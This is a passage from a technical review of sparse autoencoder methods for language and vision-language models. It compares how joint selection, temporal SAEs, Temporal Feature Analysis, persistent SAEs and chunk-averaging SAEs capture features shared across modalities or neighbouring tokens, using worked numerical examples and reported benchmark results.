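The losses from sharing in SPARC are consistent with this. When cross-reconstruction was used, switching from separate to joint selection reduced the variance explained in CLIP's text embeddings from 87 to 73 per cent, and in its image embeddings from 73 to 66 per cent. Joint selection does not harm every encoder, since the variance explained for DINOv2 rose from 7 to 69 per cent. The best single latent in the text code was also worse at predicting an image's labels, with a loss of 0.565 under the full method,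 compared with 0.490 without joint selection or cross-reconstruction (chance is 0.693). These figures suggest that sharing loses content but don't prove it, because harder optimisation could produce the same pattern.

Retrieval and zero-shot classification cannot detect the loss, because they depend only on what the modalities share. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that removing single-modality latents closes the gap between image and text embeddings without harming performance. They conclude that these latents hold modality-specific information, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that such latents help connect the modalities. But Dhimoïla and colleagues trained their SAE to give paired inputs similar codes, which may have moved shared information into other latents before the single-modality ones were removed.

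A better check for hidden content uses one modality at a time. For images, researchers can label properties that captions usually omit, such as weather or camera angle. They can then train probes to predict these properties from the joint code and from the code of a separate image SAE with the same width and sparsity. If the probes are accurate only on the separate SAE's code, the joint code has lost information that the embedding contains. A probe on the joint method's reconstruction error can then show whether the information ended up there.

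Another control, for false sharing, is to shuffle the captions before training, so that each image has an unrelated partner, and count how many latents are still active for both halves of a pair. With joint selection, this baseline may be high even though the pairs have little in common. Only a count above the baseline in the real data is evidence of shared features.

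## Using structure shared between neighbouring tokens

Neighbouring tokens may share a topic and a speaker for a whole passage, but the word, its part of speech and its place in the sentence usually change from one token to the next. Only part of the support can therefore be shared, unlike with a photo and its caption, which describe the same scene. It is also unclear how large the signal group should be, because a topic can last for five tokens or five thousand, whereas a model has a fixed number of layers.

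### One persistent latent in five tokens

Suppose the words "plants turn sunlight into energy" come from a biology textbook, and that an ideal code has one latent for the topic and one for each word:

| Latent | plants | turn | sunlight | into | energy | Length of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: biology | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.47 |
| Word: "plants" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Word: "turn" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
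| Word: "sunlight" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Word: "into" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Word: "energy" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each token has two active latents, and the group has six in total. A shared-support penalty on the whole table helps preserve the topic latent. If the decoder vectors are perpendicular, an L1 penalty with a threshold of 2 subtracts 2 from every value, which removes the topic and leaves each word at 1. With the same threshold, the L2,1 norm subtracts 2 from the length of each latent's row, which leaves the topic at 1.1 in each token and each word at 1.

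The harm comes from how the L2,1 norm treats the zeros. Suppose noise adds 0.3 to each zero. An L1 penalty with a threshold of 1 removes all this noise, but the L2,1 norm with the same threshold only shortens each word's row by about a third, which leaves noise of 0.2. Every token then has six active latents instead of two, and the latent for "plants" is weakly active on "energy".

Joint selection has the same drawback here as it does with layers. With $k = 2$, the code omits four of the words, and with $k = 6$, each token has four places that can hold only noise.

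JSM-1, which represents each token as a common part plus an individual part, fits this example much better. It needs six values, one for the topic and five for the words, while separate codes need ten and a shared support of six latents needs 30.

### Temporal sparse autoencoders

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) divides the dictionary in a similar way. It reserves 20 per cent of the latents for high-level content, such as the topic, and leaves 80 per cent for low-level content, such as the word. The high-level latents are trained to reconstruct each activation vector by themselves, and the full set is trained to reconstruct it together, so the low-level latents learn what the high-level ones leave out.

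A third term in the loss rewards similar high-level codes on adjacent tokens. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different places in the training text. If $h_t^{(i)}$ is the high-level code of the later token in pair $i$, $h_{t-1}^{(i)}$ is that of the earlier one, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the term for that pair is

$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

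plus the same expression with the earlier and later tokens exchanged. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and a token's code has a similarity of 0.9 with its own predecessor and 0.1 and 0.2 with the other two. The term is then 0.67. If the encoder gave every token the same high-level code, all three similarities would be 1 and the term would rise to 1.10. The comparison with other pairs therefore prevents the high-level code from becoming constant.

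This constraint is looser than JSM-1, in which the common part has the same values in every signal. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, so the codes (2, 1) and (4, 2) count as identical. The topic can also drift over a long passage if each step is small.

Bhalla and colleagues compared their method with a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same two-part reconstruction loss but no reward for similarity. All had about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 20. Smoothness is based on each latent's largest change between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation vector, so lower values are smoother. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

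| | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Smoothness, high-level latents | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
| Smoothness, low-level latents | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Smoothness, all latents | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The temporal loss barely worsened reconstruction, but it also hardly changed the smoothness of the code as a whole. It mainly sorted the latents, putting the persistent ones in one part and the changeable ones in the other. Pythia-160M showed the same pattern.

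Bhalla and colleagues measured semantic content by training probes on the codes of multiple-choice exam questions. The probes predicted the question's subject (semantics), which question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). The temporal SAE did clearly better than the other SAEs on semantics and context, and about as well on syntax.

The context result is close to what the loss trains for, since the loss makes tokens from one text similar to each other and different from tokens in other texts. The subject labels are a more independent test. Changes to the training of the Pythia SAE show how much depends on the details of the loss:

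| Change | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token, fewer than 25 back | −2 points | +11 | −10 |
| Make half the latents high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Penalise differences within a pair, without comparing other pairs | −7 | −10 | +1 |

The distance between the paired tokens therefore affects what the high-level latents represent. Someone who wants to track only a document's identity should choose a longer distance than someone who also wants to track grammar.

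High-level latents also worked better for steering. Across 30 concepts, they changed the subject of the generated text with less loss of coherence than Matryoshka latents. The Matryoshka latents often produced repeated tokens at high steering strengths. Bhalla and colleagues point out that steering usually raises a latent on every token, which suits latents trained to persist across tokens.

### The assumption that tokens are independent

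Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that ordinary SAEs are a poor match for language because their training objective treats tokens as independent. They interpret the SAE loss as a search for the most probable codes, in which the reconstruction error measures how well the codes fit the data and the sparsity penalty $R$ expresses what one expects of the codes beforehand. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the corresponding prior probability is a product:

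$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big).$$

Each factor contains only one token's code, so the codes are independent under this prior. Because the factors also have the same form, the prior's expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

However, a prior favours some codes without ruling out others. An encoder that processes one token at a time will still produce similar codes for two tokens with similar activation vectors. An ordinary SAE may therefore represent a topic with the same latent throughout a passage, even though its training objective does not reward this.

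Lubana and colleagues also prove that supports must sometimes change between very similar activation vectors. If the vectors near some point vary in 30 independent directions and the SAE can use only 20 latents per vector, a single support covers at most 20 of those directions. To keep the error low, the SAE has to use different supports for different vectors in that neighbourhood, so a topic latent may switch off even though the topic hasn't changed.

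Their evidence that activations are not independent comes from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation vector lay in the space spanned by the vectors of the previous 500 tokens. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions would capture about 22 per cent of the variance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The calculation also uses the current vector to find the best combination of earlier ones, so it measures overlap and does not show how well the earlier vectors predict the current one.

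They also report that the activations' effective number of dimensions grew with position in the text, which they take as a sign that later tokens need more concepts. But they calculated this number across many texts at the same position. If each of 100 texts had one active latent, and no two texts shared a latent, the measure would be 100 even though each token needed only one. The growth could instead mean that texts become more different from one another as they go on.

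### A predictable part and a new part

The method that Lubana and colleagues propose, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector as follows:

1. Convert the current and earlier activation vectors into codes with a linear map and a ReLU.
2. Use an attention layer to form a weighted average of the earlier codes. This is the predictable code $z_{p,t}$.
3. Subtract its reconstruction $D z_{p,t}$ from the current activation vector.
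4. Encode the remainder with TopK or BatchTopK. This is the new code $z_{n,t}$.
5. Reconstruct the vector as $D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$ and train on the reconstruction error.

The predictable code is not entirely predictable, because the current activation vector helps set the attention weights in step 2. It is also not sparse, since it can activate any number of latents, but within a text its values vary along only about 20 to 30 effective directions, compared with about 400 for the new code. The method is therefore closer to JSM-3, which has a non-sparse common part and a sparse part for each signal, whereas the temporal SAE is closer to JSM-1.

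On web text, the method explained 79 per cent of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80 per cent of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17 per cent of the variance by itself, while the new part explained 66 per cent. A version trained with the predictable part alone explained 40 per cent of the variance on web text and 29 per cent on stories. These two figures are a better guide to how much information context can supply than the predictable part's share of the length, because a vector can be long without varying much.

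As in JSM-1, the split between the predictable and new parts can be ambiguous, and the two compete during training to explain the same activations. In Llama, the new part often became dominant late in training and left the predictable part useless. Lubana and colleagues prevented this by replacing TopK with BatchTopK. In a layer about 81 per cent of the way through the model, the predictable part never became dominant. They suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such layers better because the network discards context there to predict the next word.

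### Persistence without a temporal loss

If persistence appears only when the loss rewards it, it may reveal little about the network. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore looked for it in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, whose losses do not link neighbouring tokens. They measured the projection $p_j^{(t)}$ of each activation vector onto the decoder direction of latent $j$. The persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

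$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid z_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid z_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}.$$

For example, if the projection is 1 on average, 5 when the latent is active, and 2 after ten more tokens, the persistence at ten tokens is 0.25.

As a control, Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different documents, which keeps the structure within each sentence but removes the common topic. Persistence declined more slowly in real documents than in the control in both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Adding a latent's earlier activations to the reconstruction of a later token reduced reconstruction error, but only when those activations came from the true preceding text.

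This is good evidence that the activations have some persistence before any temporal loss acts on them. It is weaker evidence for a shared support, because the projection can stay above average while the latent is inactive. It also does not prove that the network stores the topic, because words such as "leaf" and "root" recur in a biology text, and each occurrence could raise the projection again.

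An untrained network would be a useful control for this, since words recur in its input too and its attention layers still mix earlier tokens into later ones. Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Lubana and colleagues report such a test. Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions of activation vectors when they measured effective dimensions, but they did not train their method on shuffled data. Training a temporal SAE on pairs from unrelated texts would show how much smoothness the loss can produce when there is no common topic.

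The three methods differ in how much persistence they build in. The temporal SAE's encoder reads one token at a time, so it cannot copy a latent's value from the token before. Its loss can only favour directions along which the activations already persist. Temporal Feature Analysis averages earlier codes, which makes its predictable part smooth partly by design. The same applies to the SAE that Luo and colleagues developed, which gives each latent a state $h_j$ that decays at a learned rate:

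$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's sparse activation on the current token, and the decoder uses the state. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, half of the state remains after about seven tokens. With 0.999, the highest value allowed, half remains after about 700.

Most latents ended up with short timescales and a small minority with long ones, and the distributions were similar across random seeds. With this method, the user does not have to decide in advance that 20 per cent of latents should persist. Latents with higher $\lambda_j$ also had higher measured persistence, so the learned rates reflect the activations to some extent. A probe on the slowest latents predicted the current subject nearly as well as a probe on latents chosen using subject labels.

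### Topic boundaries

A change of topic can show whether a persistent latent follows the text's content or just changes slowly. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one sequence. Most of the strongest high-level latents switched on or off clearly at the boundaries between texts, but some remained active in later, unrelated texts.

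These latents may be active because the network retains the earlier context, or because they respond to something general, such as formal prose. Running the later text by itself would help distinguish the two explanations, because a latent that depends on the earlier text should then be inactive.

Lubana and colleagues compared codes within and across events in 50 short stories that GPT-5 wrote with sudden changes of event. Predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while ordinary SAE codes had low similarity overall. However, tokens in the same event are also closer together, so any slowly changing code would show some of this difference. A stricter test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, with and without an event boundary between them.

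A decaying state carries some of the old topic across a boundary. With $\lambda_j = 0.95$, 36 per cent of the state remains 20 tokens into the new text, even if the latent's current activation falls to zero at once. The token-level activations $a_j$ are therefore safer than the states for locating a change of topic.

### Averaging before encoding

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) average the activation vectors of a chunk of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens and encode the average, so they don't have to choose neighbouring pairs. In the five-token example, averaging leaves the topic at 2 but lowers each word from 3 to 0.6. An encoder that could keep only one latent would therefore keep the topic when encoding the average, instead of the word it would keep when encoding a token on its own.

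One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs a chunk's average, and another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the adjacent chunk. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so attention cannot copy information between them, and only information present in both texts can help the prediction.

Wang and colleagues trained these SAEs and a temporal SAE on the same billion tokens, using activations from Qwen3.5-9B. They tested how well each SAE could match a chunk of text to another chunk of the same document when the two shared few words. The correct chunk was among the top five results in 77.0 per cent of searches with Cross-Chunk and 64.1 per cent with the temporal SAE, the best of the token-level methods. Cross-Chunk has an advantage here because its training also pairs chunks of the same document.

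Another test measured detection of backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. When cue words such as "wait" were removed, Mean-Chunk detected 66 per cent of cases and the temporal SAE detected less than 5 per cent. Backtracking is brief, so a loss that rewards persistence from token to token does little to help the SAE learn it.

Wang and colleagues measured persistence across chunks by calculating how often a latent is active in both of two adjacent chunks, then subtracting the rate for chunks from different documents to correct for chance overlap. Cross-Chunk scored highest on this measure. But its codes cannot show which token activated a latent, so locating a feature within a passage still requires a token-level code.
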